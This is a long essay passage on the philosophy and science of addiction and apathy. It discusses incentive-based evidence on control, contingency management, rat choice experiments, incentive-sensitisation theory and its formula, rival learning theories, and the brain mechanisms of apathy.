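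If people with addictions can refrain, it is puzzling that they so often harm themselves by not refraining. *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (Pickard, 2026) is mainly about this puzzle. Pickard argues that addiction is neither simply a brain disease nor a moral failing, though she allows that brain pathology may also matter. In her view, people keep using drugs for many different reasons: to cope with suffering, to harm themselves, or because they think of themselves as addicts. In an excerpt on identity, she reports an informal study by the psychologist Robert West of chronic smokers who had given up that week. Half called themselves ex-smokers, and half of those were not smoking six months later. All those who had called themselves smokers had started again. If being an addict is a large part of someone's identity, giving up drugs may mean losing their friends,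 their routine and their sense of themselves, and a modest reward may not outweigh that. In that case, failure to respond to an incentive is weak evidence that they have lost control.

### What people and rats will give up drugs for

Some of the evidence for Pickard's empirical premise comes from laboratory experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Carl Hart and colleagues (2000), in which people who used cocaine passed up the drug for modest alternative rewards. Pickard (2017), in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*, stresses that participants in such experiments can have the money "then and there". Paying participants immediately removes a delay found in ordinary life, where the pleasure or relief of a drug comes at once and most of the costs come later. Heyman thinks this difference in timing is much of what makes drugs addictive, since taking the drug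 can be the best choice for the next hour even when it is the worst for the next year.

Contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for staying off drugs, extends the same idea over months. Henden (2012), in *Addictive actions*, describes a programme for cocaine addiction that Heyman had discussed in an earlier book. Patients received practical counselling about work, training and family, and each drug-free urine test earned them a voucher for modest goods such as cinema passes and sports equipment. The voucher's value rose with each further week of abstinence and returned to the starting level after a positive test, so patients lost much more by lapsing after ten clean weeks than after one. These patients had significantly higher rates of abstinence than either a group who had traditional psychological counselling or a group who received vouchers whether or not they abstained.

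The comparison with free vouchers indicates that the condition attached to the reward made a difference, not just the extra money or attention. A later study found that the benefit lasted after the vouchers stopped. Over the following year, the proportion of voucher patients who were free of drugs rose from 60 to almost 80 per cent. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports another trial, in which Stephen Higgins and colleagues combined incentives with education about drugs. Their patients stayed off cocaine for significantly longer than patients in a 12-step programme.

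Professional monitoring has the largest stakes. Holton and Berridge give the example of anaesthesiologists and airline pilots who must pass frequent random drug tests once their employers have detected an addiction. They are nearly in the position of a man with a policeman at his elbow. But they also have more education and better careers than most patients, and Heyman reports that people with more schooling and higher incomes are more likely to quit anyway.

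Most people who recover do so without vouchers or random tests. Heyman uses a survey of more than 42,000 Americans, which asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug how long the dependence had lasted. Half of those who became dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at clinically significant levels within four years. For cannabis, it took six years for half to stop, and for alcohol 16. The data fit a curve on which the yearly chance of recovery stays the same however long the person has been dependent. That chance is about 16 per cent for cocaine, 11 per cent for cannabis and 4 per cent for alcohol. Heyman argues that if drugs progressively destroyed the ability to stop, the chance should fall over time.

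He adds that those who quit tend to mention money, fear of the law and a wish to be better parents or to make their own parents proud, all of which influence other large decisions too. These are much closer to ordinary reasons than a cinema pass is, so this is some of the most important evidence for Pickard's side. But it is correlational, and people are explaining their own past conduct, often in terms that reflect well on them. A steady job might give someone a reason to stop, or it might keep him away from the people and places that set off his craving. The same problem arises with the American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Lee Robins found that only 5 per cent were still addicted in the first year after their return, but going home had changed both their incentives and their surroundings.

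Experiments on rats can separate some of these influences. In early experiments, rats with unlimited access to cocaine pressed the lever for it so persistently that they neglected food and water, and 90 per cent died within three weeks. Serge Ahmed later gave rats a choice between a lever that delivered a drug and one that delivered sweet water. Choosing either withdrew both levers. About 90 per cent of the rats chose the water, even when the drug dose was high, the water took many more presses to earn, and the rat had a long history of escalating drug use. Marco Venniro and colleagues replaced the water with the company of another rat, and almost every rat chose company over the drug. Pickard concludes that the rats in the early experiments died because their cages contained nothing better than cocaine.

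Experimenters can reverse the preference, however. Venniro's rats chose the drug over company when choosing company brought a strong enough electric shock or a long enough wait. In the sweet water experiments, the water arrived within seconds, whereas an injected drug takes tens of seconds to reach its peak effect. When experimenters delayed both rewards by an average of 40 seconds, the rats switched to the drug. So their choice of water seems to have depended partly on getting it sooner.

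Pickard also concedes that the rats may not have been pursuing a goal. A habit grows stronger the more reward it has brought, so a rat with two competing habits may press the water lever without aiming to get water. Its behaviour would be sensitive to incentives, and voluntary by Heyman's criterion, but the rat would not be acting for a reason, even in the minimal sense of doing something to get what it wants.

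### Compulsion that leaves choice intact

Few researchers now claim that addictive desires are strictly irresistible. Even Robinson and Berridge, who attribute addiction to an over-reactive "wanting" system, agree in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that people with addictions may adjust their drug use for a time in response to incentives or threats. Researchers still disagree about whether addiction can impair control without making desires irresistible.

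Henden thinks addictive behavior can be compulsive even though it responds to incentives. He accepts the evidence from vouchers and agrees that people with addictions are able to refrain, but he denies that they are merely weak-willed. In J. L. Austin's example of weakness, a diner at a college table calmly takes two portions of ice cream although he believes he shouldn't, and makes no effort to stop himself. People with addictions, by contrast, often sincerely try to resist, sometimes making great sacrifices, and fail. Henden proposes that an action is compulsive if it belongs to a habit that the person would find extremely difficult to break even if she sincerely tried, because a split in her motivation disrupts her deliberation and her will. She may still have been able to avoid a single act within the habit.

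Henden developed this view with Hans Olav Melberg and Ole Røgeberg in *Alternative Models of Addiction*, a collection edited by Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015). They compare addiction with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A woman who washes her hands repeatedly for fear of contamination can learn in therapy to pat a dog and then put off washing, for longer at each session, because the therapist has given her a reason to. Clinicians still call her washing compulsive. If any response to incentives ruled out compulsion, her hand-washing would not count as compulsive, even though it is the standard example of a compulsion.

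This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the voucher trials that addiction involves no compulsion. But *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* points out that a weaker notion of compulsion explains less. If we say that someone could have resisted the drug, but only with great difficulty, we still have to explain why she didn't make the effort, whereas "she couldn't help it" would explain why she took it. Difficulty by itself is also a doubtful excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is hard to get up early for work or to mark badly written essays, and nobody thinks we have impaired control over those things.

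Henden can answer that it matters how hard it is to refrain. He compares two people who inject heroin against their own better judgement, one addicted and the other experimenting. He says we criticise the experimenter more because she needed only to try a little harder. That seems right, but it depends on our already believing that refraining is harder for the addicted person, and the incentive test does not measure that difficulty.

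Relapse is a problem for the view that people with addictions have intact control. Typically, a person tries to stop, succeeds for days or weeks, starts again, and repeats the cycle several times. Many go to meetings several times a week or take burdensome medication to help them abstain. It would be strange to go to such trouble if they could simply choose to abstain.

Pickard admits that the man who put down the poisoned vodka would probably get up and find another bar. But she denies that a craving builds up until it becomes irresistible. Even at the moment he finally drinks, she argues, some fact about the glass could still have stopped him. To explain why he will probably drink in the end, she turns to Chandra Sripada, who locates the fault in the processes of control rather than in the strength of desire. To resist a craving, a person has to notice it, direct her attention, reason and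 correct herself. Each step sometimes fails by chance in anyone, and a person who has cravings all day has to repeat these steps so often that one will probably fail.

Suppose a woman has 20 cravings a day and a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. Her chance of avoiding drugs would be about 82 per cent for a day, 24 per cent for a week and one in 400 for 30 days. She would look like someone who can resist whenever she tries but always relapses. If a reward made her more careful and raised her chance of resisting each craving to 99.9 per cent, her chance of lasting 30 days would rise to about 55 per cent. She would be highly sensitive to incentives because her control was unreliable.

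Sripada has also suggested that people with addictions lack control over a stream of distorted thoughts. They often see themselves as inadequate, their future as bleak and the drug as a great relief, and they don't reliably recognise these impressions as false and correct them. This would explain why people in several surveys rated their desires for drugs as only moderately strong. In *How Addicts Lose Control*, Levy similarly concludes that cues shift a person's mental states, so that she controls her behaviour but not the states that guide it. On both accounts, the loss of control is partly a failure of receptivity to reasons. Someone who briefly believes that she cannot cope without a drink does not fully recognise her reason to refuse it. A voucher could help by giving her a reason to refuse that is hard to misjudge.

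### From a payment to other reasons

Tadros (2023), in *Craving and Control*, argues that someone with an addiction might gain control when the disincentives to using are strong and lack it when they are weak. This challenges Pickard, and Holton and Berridge, who draw conclusions about control in general from the observation that people with addictions refrain when the disincentives are strong or vivid.

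He gives three ways in which this could happen. The first, which comes from Gary Watson, is that the competing incentive may itself compel. Harry is addicted to heroin and cocaine, and takes heroin when only heroin is available. If he could have either but not both, he would take cocaine, and so would give up heroin without exercising any self-control. Second, the stakes may strengthen a person's self-control, which requires concentration. A police officer's presence may help a man concentrate on his resolution not to take heroin. Third, the stakes may weaken the craving itself by drawing attention away from it. Tadros compares two victims of the same torture, one protecting some money and the other protecting his child, who is strapped to a bomb. The second seems better able to hold out, perhaps because the child's danger leaves less of his mind for the pain.

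Harry's case is the least worrying for Pickard, since it is hard to believe that a cinema pass compels anyone. The other possibilities are more serious, and supporters of contingency management have proposed something close to them. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* suggests that the treatment works because a concrete alternative reward forces the patient to deliberate, and Pickard thinks this is likely when the rewards are small. If so, a patient who weighs a voucher against cocaine is acting on a different mechanism, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, from the one he acted on last week, when he bought cocaine without deliberating. His abstinence then shows that his deliberation responds to reasons, but not that the process behind his drug use does.

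Tadros would replace the incentive test with the simpler question of whether the person would have controlled himself if he had tried. Incentives are useful only because they get people to try. An advantage of this question is that failed attempts to quit, which the policeman test leaves out, become directly relevant. However, a failed attempt is hard to tell from a half-hearted one. Tadros concludes only that the evidence from incentives is weaker than it looks, and that people's reports of being unable to stop deserve some weight against it.

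The evidence refutes the claim that people with addictions will take drugs whatever happens. It also shows that many of them can recognise and act on a reward that is certain, close and easy to picture. To infer that they can also act on a promise made last month, or on a child's welfare over the next ten years, we would need something like the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Fischer is prepared to give up that claim. Reasons-responsiveness also requires recognising reasons, and a man who abstains for a voucher has not shown that he would keep his daughter's interests in mind when no one was testing him.

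Money is a different kind of reason from his daughter's interests, and it also arrives sooner and more vividly. The trials do not separate these two differences, and a better experiment would vary them independently. Suppose the man ignores his daughter's welfare on an ordinary evening but stays sober if she telephones just before he would have gone out. He can then act on a moral reason but lacks a reliable way of having it in mind at the right time. If he goes out after the call but would have stayed at home for a voucher, we can infer very little from his response to the voucher about what he could do for her. The patients who remained free of drugs after their vouchers ended are some evidence for the first, more hopeful possibility, because something else must have been keeping them off cocaine by then. They had also had counselling about their jobs and families, so they may have gained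 new reasons or come to see old ones more clearly.

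## Incentive sensitisation and the pull of drug cues

People with addictions often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, typically when they encounter something they associate with the drug, such as a pipe or the street where they used to buy it. Some no longer expect to enjoy the drug. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed the theory of incentive sensitisation in 1993 partly to explain such relapses. If they are right, a cue can make someone want a drug far more than she likes it or expects to like it, without giving her any new reason to take it.

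### From pleasure to "wanting"

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and his colleagues tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes an experiment in which they destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and drinking voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths. When the experimenters boosted dopamine instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no more pleasure in it.

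Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces incentive salience, or "wanting", rather than pleasure, or "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which depends on what a person expects to be good. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a cue has incentive salience if it attracts the animal, if the animal will work just to obtain it, and if it makes the animal try harder for the reward. The bell that got Nora out of the bar set off a routine without doing any of these things or making her want anything.

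Suppose a man takes cocaine every weekend in the same flat. Each dose releases dopamine, and he comes to associate the drug with the flat and the mirror on the table. If he is vulnerable, the repeated doses also sensitise his dopamine system, so the same dose releases more dopamine than it used to. This change can last for years after he stops. When he later sees the mirror, or vividly imagines it, his dopamine system over-reacts and he has a burst of "wanting" for cocaine, even if cocaine gives him no more pleasure than before.

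Between cues, a sensitised system may behave normally. Craving also depends on the setting. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. Many people who use drugs may never become sensitised, which could help explain why only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted.

The theory has changed little since 1993, but Robinson and Berridge have corrected one misunderstanding. A figure in their original paper showed liking for the drug falling as "wanting" rose, and some critics took this fall to be part of the theory. Robinson and Berridge say the theory requires only that the gap between "wanting" and liking widen. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

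### A formula for the pull of a cue

Food cues attract a hungry animal much more than a full one, an idea that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned it into a formula:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

The left side is the pull of a cue, s, at the moment t when the animal meets it. On the right, rₜ is the learned value of the reward that goes with the cue, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the animal's body and brain, such as hunger or sensitisation. V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of whatever comes next, discounted by γ, a number below 1, because it is further off. The function r̃ usually multiplies rₜ by κ, but if the cue changes from repulsive to attractive, or the reverse, it adds log κ to rₜ instead. When the animal is in the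 same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the cue's pull equals its learned value.

If a cue has a learned value of 1.3 and later rewards are ignored, sensitisation that raises κ to 5 increases the cue's pull to 6.5, although the animal has learned nothing new about the reward. If a cue for something disgusting has a learned value of −1.3, multiplying by 5 would make it more repulsive, at −6.5, but adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, makes it mildly attractive, at 0.3. Adding also preserves the order of rewards. If three salt solutions have values of −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3, adding 1.6 to each leaves the mildest as the best, whereas multiplying by a negative number would make the most disgusting one the best.

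Nobody measures κ independently, and the modeller chooses between multiplying and adding according to whether the cue's value has changed sign. To that extent, the formula describes results rather than predicting them. But it does make the distinctive prediction that a rise in κ strengthens the pull only of a cue that comes immediately before the reward. Suppose a rat hears one sound, then a second, and then gets sugar worth 1. If γ is 0.9 and κ rises from 1 to 4, the pull of the second sound rises from 1 to 4. The pull of the first stays at 0.9, because no reward comes immediately after it for κ to multiply.

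Zhang and colleagues report that neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries reward signals, normally responded most to the first sound, which predicted everything that followed. After sensitisation or a dose of amphetamine, the response shifted towards the second sound. This shift was present from the second sound's first presentations after treatment and required no new learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this result supports the model only if prediction peaks at the first sound and "wanting" at the second.

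### Sugar, salt and shocks

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested whether dopamine affects behaviour in the same way. On some days their rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and on others they learned that a certain sound meant free sugar. The experimenters then played the sound while the rats could press the lever but received no sugar. Rats press more when they hear such a sound. Psychologists call this effect Pavlovian-instrumental transfer because a cue the rat learned about passively strengthens an action it learned to perform for a reward.

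Holton and Berridge report that the experimenters injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the rats' brains. During the sound, these rats pressed more than four times as often as before it, and over 50 per cent more than undrugged rats that heard the same sound. The extra pressing stopped when the sound stopped. Amphetamine did not make the rats press more in silence or show more signs of pleasure when they ate sugar. In a second experiment, rats that had received amphetamine earlier but none for ten days pressed twice as often during the sound as rats that had never received the drug. This second result comes close to demonstrating incentive sensitisation directly, though the reward was sugar rather than a drug.

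*Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* (Peciña, Schulkin and Berridge, 2006) found that a brain chemical could strengthen a cue's effect even in a version of the test that excludes stress relief and frustration as motives. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) found that these dopamine pathways matter when a cue prompts a rat to seek a reward, but not when the rat goes to collect it.

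The sound may have made Wyvell's rats expect sugar, and amphetamine may have exaggerated that expectation. Robinson and Berridge (2013) addressed this possibility in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* by using a cue for something the rats had only ever found disgusting. (This was Mike Robinson, not the co-author of the 1993 theory.) Whenever one lever came out of the wall, the rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. A second lever preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

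The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Because the rats had not tasted salt in their new state, they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant. Once their sodium had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

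This experiment separates "wanting" from learned value but not from "liking", because the rats also liked the salt when they finally tasted it. It is also uncertain whether the mechanism is the one in Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory. Dopamine-linked brain regions became much more active when the rats met the lever in their new state, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of that system, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt.

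Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a rod that gave painful electric shocks to separate "wanting" from "liking". A normal rat touches such a rod once or twice and then avoids it. The experimenters used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever some rats came near the rod. These rats kept touching it despite repeated shocks, and would climb over a barrier to reach it. When the experimenters paired the same stimulation with sugar or cocaine instead, rats pursued whichever one they had received with it and ignored the other.

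The stimulation seems to amplify rats' reactions to whatever they are dealing with, in a direction that depends on the situation. When Warlow and colleagues paired the stimulation with harmless, neutral objects, it did not make the rats seek them out, and when they used it during fear training, it made the rats more defensive. These results count against the idea that the rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the stimulation. A follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, found that stimulating only the amygdala neurons that respond to dopamine through D1 receptors was enough to attract rats to the rod. These experiments show that "wanting" can occur without "liking" when a scientist intervenes in the brain. They don't show how often drugs have so extreme an effect on people, though Terry Robinson and Berridge suggest it may happen in a few cases.

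### The evidence in people

Some of the best human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients who have lost much of their dopamine still rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even if they are apathetic about getting them. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as urges to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave far more of their medication than doctors prescribe, sometimes most strongly just after a dose, although they like it no more than other patients do. Because the urges begin after treatment, these cases are better evidence of causation than comparisons between people with and without addictions. But the patients have a brain disease, and many who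 take the same drugs develop no such urges.

Marian Fischman's work on cocaine suggests that people can pursue a drug without knowing it. Her participants could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo, and often insisted that they were trying each equally, but they repeatedly chose the cocaine. If they did not know they were receiving cocaine, they could not have cited it as their reason. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as unconscious "wanting", but the drug might simply have reinforced the button press without making the participants want anything.

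There is also some direct evidence of sensitisation in people. *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* cites a study in which repeated doses of amphetamine increased the amount of dopamine that a dose released. Some other brain scans seem to conflict with this. They find fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions, which some researchers take as a sign of too little dopamine activity. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss, and that a laboratory without drug cues is unlikely to reveal an over-reaction to them. The second reply could explain away almost any negative result, but researchers have tested it. Cocaine users showed sensitised dopamine responses when they prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing.

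The theory may not cover every drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* argues that models in which all drug reward depends on dopamine cannot explain why rats and people value heroin and cocaine so differently in different settings. Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer yes in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, but acknowledge that this answer is controversial. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory "useful, but incomplete" because the theory concentrates on what increases motivation and neglects what normally limits it.

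### Whether drugs distort learning instead

The main rival theory holds that addictive drugs distort what people learn about rewards. On this theory, a burst of dopamine is a prediction error, a signal that an outcome was better than expected. Suppose an animal has eaten four strawberries worth 5 on average, and a fifth is worth 10. The error is 5, and since this is the fifth strawberry, the average rises by a fifth of that, to 6. The errors shrink as expectations become more accurate. But a drug that releases dopamine directly can produce an error even when the animal predicted its effects perfectly, so the drug's learned value keeps rising.

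Whether someone with an addiction is responding to reasons depends partly on which theory is right. If the learning theory is right, she acts on a mistaken estimate of how good the drug will be, much as Othello acts on a mistaken belief about Desdemona. If incentive sensitisation is right, she may know exactly how good or bad the drug will be and still "want" it intensely. Holton and Berridge can accept the arithmetic in the strawberry example, but they think dopamine changes the strength of a desire, not a belief about pleasure.

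They point out that rats with almost no dopamine can still learn to be disgusted by a food they used to like, and that mice bred to lack dopamine can learn which cues predict a reward. The salt experiment is also a problem for the simplest form of the learning theory, known as model-free learning, in which the brain stores a value for each cue and updates it only through experience. The stored value of the salt lever was negative, and the rats had no new experience of salt before they approached it.

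A model-based learner, which predicts what will follow and evaluates it afresh, could do better. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats did something like this, remembering that the lever meant saltiness, which their new need made attractive. Zhang and colleagues had already accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated planner might revalue salt before tasting it. But they thought it would be odd for a planner to work out that a goal was valuable and then abandon it whenever the cue disappeared, as the lever-pressing in Wyvell's experiment would require. The evidence counts heavily against stored values as the whole explanation of "wanting". It does not rule out that drugs also distort learning, and both processes could operate in the same person.

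### A middle path between compulsion and choice

Holton and Berridge use incentive sensitisation to argue that addiction is neither irresistible compulsion nor ordinary choice. If it were ordinary choice, they say, people who had been through withdrawal should be among the least likely to take drugs again, since they have already paid the cost of stopping and know what addiction is like. In fact they are much more likely to take drugs than people who never started. (They also still have whatever led them to drugs in the first place, so the comparison is not entirely fair.)

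In their view, addictive desires differ from ordinary ones in two ways. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg will usually lose the desire if she decides Moscow would be better, but a craving typically survives the belief that the drug is harmful. She also weighs her desire to visit when deciding what to do, whereas a craving leads fairly directly to action unless the person stops it.

A person with an addiction can often resist a craving, because self-control is a separate capacity that addiction may weaken but does not abolish. On this account, a random drug test works by giving a pilot a strong reason to use his self-control, even if it doesn't reduce his craving. Vague worries about health work less well because one more dose never seems to make much difference. Beliefs about addiction also matter, since a person convinced she will eventually give in has less reason to make the effort.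 Holton and Berridge suggest that people often recover around the age of 30 partly because self-control matures into the mid-twenties and concerns about partners and careers become more pressing. But they admit they have no real account of how craving and self-control interact, so their theory explains why drugs are hard to resist much better than it explains why the same person resists at some times and gives in at others.

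Terry Robinson and Berridge are more willing to use the word "compulsion". They compare addiction with starvation, which makes people dream of food and find it nearly irresistible. They say this sort of compulsion distorts choice rather than overriding it.

### Bypassed or biased deliberation

In *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making*, Burdman gives a different explanation of how cues weaken the response to reasons. He observes that people with addictions usually decide knowingly to take drugs. When they deliberate, he suggests, considerations in favour of the drug come to mind more easily and hold their attention longer. Considerations against it then drop out of mind and don't affect the decision, even though the person would still endorse them if asked.

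A man is deciding whether to go to a party where there will be cocaine, and his daughter has a recital the next morning. If his desire is insulated from his judgement, as Holton and Berridge suppose, he may think clearly about the recital, conclude that he should stay at home, and go anyway. If Burdman is right, he may weigh up the evening and decide to go because he kept thinking about how good it would feel to relax and hardly thought about the recital. In the first case he recognises the reason but doesn't act on it, which is a failure of reactivity. The second is closer to a failure of receptivity, though a local one, since he knows about the recital and would have thought of it in most other decisions.

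Burdman's account therefore does not require a general loss of reasons-responsiveness. Unlike Levy's, it also does not require the man's opinion of cocaine to change for the evening. Burdman presents it as one part of the explanation of addiction and describes the evidence as indirect. Drug cues attract the visual attention of people with addictions, and thoughts about drugs tend to linger in their working memory, but these findings do not show what happens when someone weighs reasons.

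The two accounts are compatible, and the biased attention may itself be an effect of incentive salience. Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that lowering dopamine makes alcohol cues less distracting, and that heroin users whose attention is more strongly drawn to heroin cues are more likely to relapse within three months. The two accounts also seem to fit different cases. Biased attention is the more natural explanation when someone spends an afternoon arranging to buy a drug, while insulated desire better fits someone who takes it while saying that she shouldn't. An experimenter could compare the accounts by reminding people of their reason not to take the drug while they face the cue. If attention is the whole problem, a photograph of the man's daughter on his phone should help a great deal. If the desire is insulated, the photograph should help only to the extent that it gets him to exert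 self-control.

In *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Quinn Gibson asks what kind of mental state the neuroscience has found. The title refers to Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the world as science describes it and the world of persons who have reasons. Philosophers such as R. Jay Wallace distinguish desires, which simply come over us, from intentions, which we form by deciding and which lead to action unless we revise them. Gibson argues that the "wanting" a drug cue triggers is neither. It arises unbidden and regardless of our judgement, as hunger does, but it controls action as an intention does, so Gibson calls it a "hybrid intention".

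On this view, a hybrid intention can partly excuse someone for taking a drug, and the excuse is stronger the closer the state is to literal compulsion. Gibson thinks that because people with addictions respond to incentives and often recover, we should still treat them as agents and may sometimes criticise those who fail to recover despite plenty of support.

The comparison with intentions is only partly convincing. An intention to visit the dentist on Friday survives while one thinks about other things, and helps one plan the week. The extra "wanting" in Wyvell's rats ended when the sound stopped. A sensitised animal keeps its disposition to respond to the cue, but a lasting disposition to have short-lived urges is not much like an intention. Gibson's idea fits a smoker reaching for a cigarette better than it fits the hours someone may spend finding money and a dealer, which plainly involve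 deliberation.

### When the response outruns the reasons

Suppose a woman values an evening's cocaine at 1 and a voucher for staying off it at 3. With no drug cues around, κ is 1 and she takes the voucher. Then she passes her old dealer's house and κ rises to 4. If she follows the stronger pull, she now chooses cocaine, but a voucher worth 5 would still stop her. She is incentive-sensitive on both occasions, as the patients in the voucher trials were. After the cue, she needs a larger voucher to abstain, although the values of the cocaine and the original voucher haven't changed.

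The strength of "wanting" can change without departing from reasons. Approaching the salt lever went against everything the rats had experienced, but it suited what their bodies now needed. Sensitisation can also strengthen "wanting" when the body has no such need.

Someone who holds a desire-based theory of reasons might object that the woman's craving gives her a stronger reason to take cocaine, so her response does follow her reasons. That is hard to accept if she expects little pleasure from the drug and would gladly be rid of the craving. Her desires to keep her job and look after her children also give her reasons on this theory, and those desires are as strong as they were before she passed the house.

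To reveal this, an experimenter would have to find the smallest voucher she would accept in a bare office, and then in a room containing the equipment she had used for taking cocaine. A single offer would not be enough, because she would accept a large enough voucher in either place. If she required a larger voucher in the second room, despite having learned nothing new about the drug or the voucher, the difference would measure how far the cue, rather than her reasons, determined the strength of her response.

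## Apathy and the loss of response to reward

People with apathy do very little, even for things they would enjoy, whereas a person whose "wanting" system over-reacts to drug cues may go to great lengths for something she no longer enjoys. Paralysis, low consciousness or lost intellect cannot explain the inactivity of people with apathy. In the most severe form, patients rarely start anything themselves but often do what someone asks of them. In one experiment, such patients squeezed a handle as hard as the experimenters told them to, but did not squeeze harder for more money. They fail the incentive test, at least for money. It is less clear whether they also fail the reasons test, because following an instruction might itself be acting for a reason.

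### Able but inactive

Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018), in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, report that apathy affects about half of people with Alzheimer's disease and about 30 per cent of those who have had a major stroke. For more than a fifth of people with Parkinson's disease, it is one of the symptoms that first bring them to a doctor. It often accompanies depression but also occurs without it. One patient in the paper, who had disease of the brain's small blood vessels, used to sew all her daughter's clothes but now mostly watched television. When the doctor asked what was stopping her from reading, she answered, "Absolutely nothing." She said her mood was good, and she still enjoyed the cinema when her daughter took her.

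Doctors have traditionally described apathy as a loss of motivation. The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois object that this assumes a psychological cause for the patient's behaviour, as Kalis and Kaiser (2018) explain in *‘Early Stage’ Instrumental Irrationality*. Levy and Dubois define apathy as an observable reduction in goal-directed behaviour, whatever its cause. Clinicians usually distinguish an emotional component, a cognitive one and a failure to activate behaviour, but it is uncertain whether these correspond to separate brain systems.

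The failure to activate behaviour is most obvious in auto-activation deficit, also called athymhormia. It typically follows damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Habib describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and was keen on gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. A scan showed small strokes on both sides, mainly in the caudate nucleus, which is part of the basal ganglia. His memory and concentration were intact, but he did very badly on a test of working out the rule for sorting cards.

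The patient would sit silently in front of the neurologist until he was asked a question, then answer briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. Over seven years he never seemed bored, anxious or sad. He still did some teaching, and explained, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm."

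Other patients do even less. Habib cites a woman of 19 with carbon monoxide poisoning, whose parents left her on a bench in their village square one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. The neurologists who reported her case said that such patients did nothing unless someone prompted them, but performed correctly when the prompting was strong enough. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails.

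### From having an idea to seeing it through

Suppose Nora has a free Saturday and would like to see a friend. She has to think of something they could do, judge that it is worth the trouble, pick up the phone, and try again if nobody answers. Apathy could result from a failure at any of these steps.

There is some evidence that apathy can result from a failure to think of options. Kalis and Kaiser report that people with schizophrenia who generate fewer options for action tend to be more apathetic. This is only a correlation, and apathy could also be the cause, since inactive people may get less practice at thinking of things to do.

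Researchers have done much more work on effort-based choice, which is how people and animals weigh rewards against effort. In a typical experiment, a rat can climb a 30-centimetre barrier to reach a large amount of food or walk freely to a small amount. Healthy rats usually climb. After damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, they mostly choose the small amount. If both routes require the same effort, they choose the larger amount again, so they still prefer more food. Blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens shifts rats' choices in a similar way.

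Patients might turn down an effortful task because the reward attracts them too little or because the effort puts them off too much. Le Heron and colleagues report two studies, one of Parkinson's disease and one of an inherited disease of the brain's small vessels, in which patients accepted or refused offers of reward for physical effort. Apathetic patients refused more offers but accepted even very hard work when the reward was large enough. The researchers concluded that these patients were less sensitive to reward but no more sensitive to effort.

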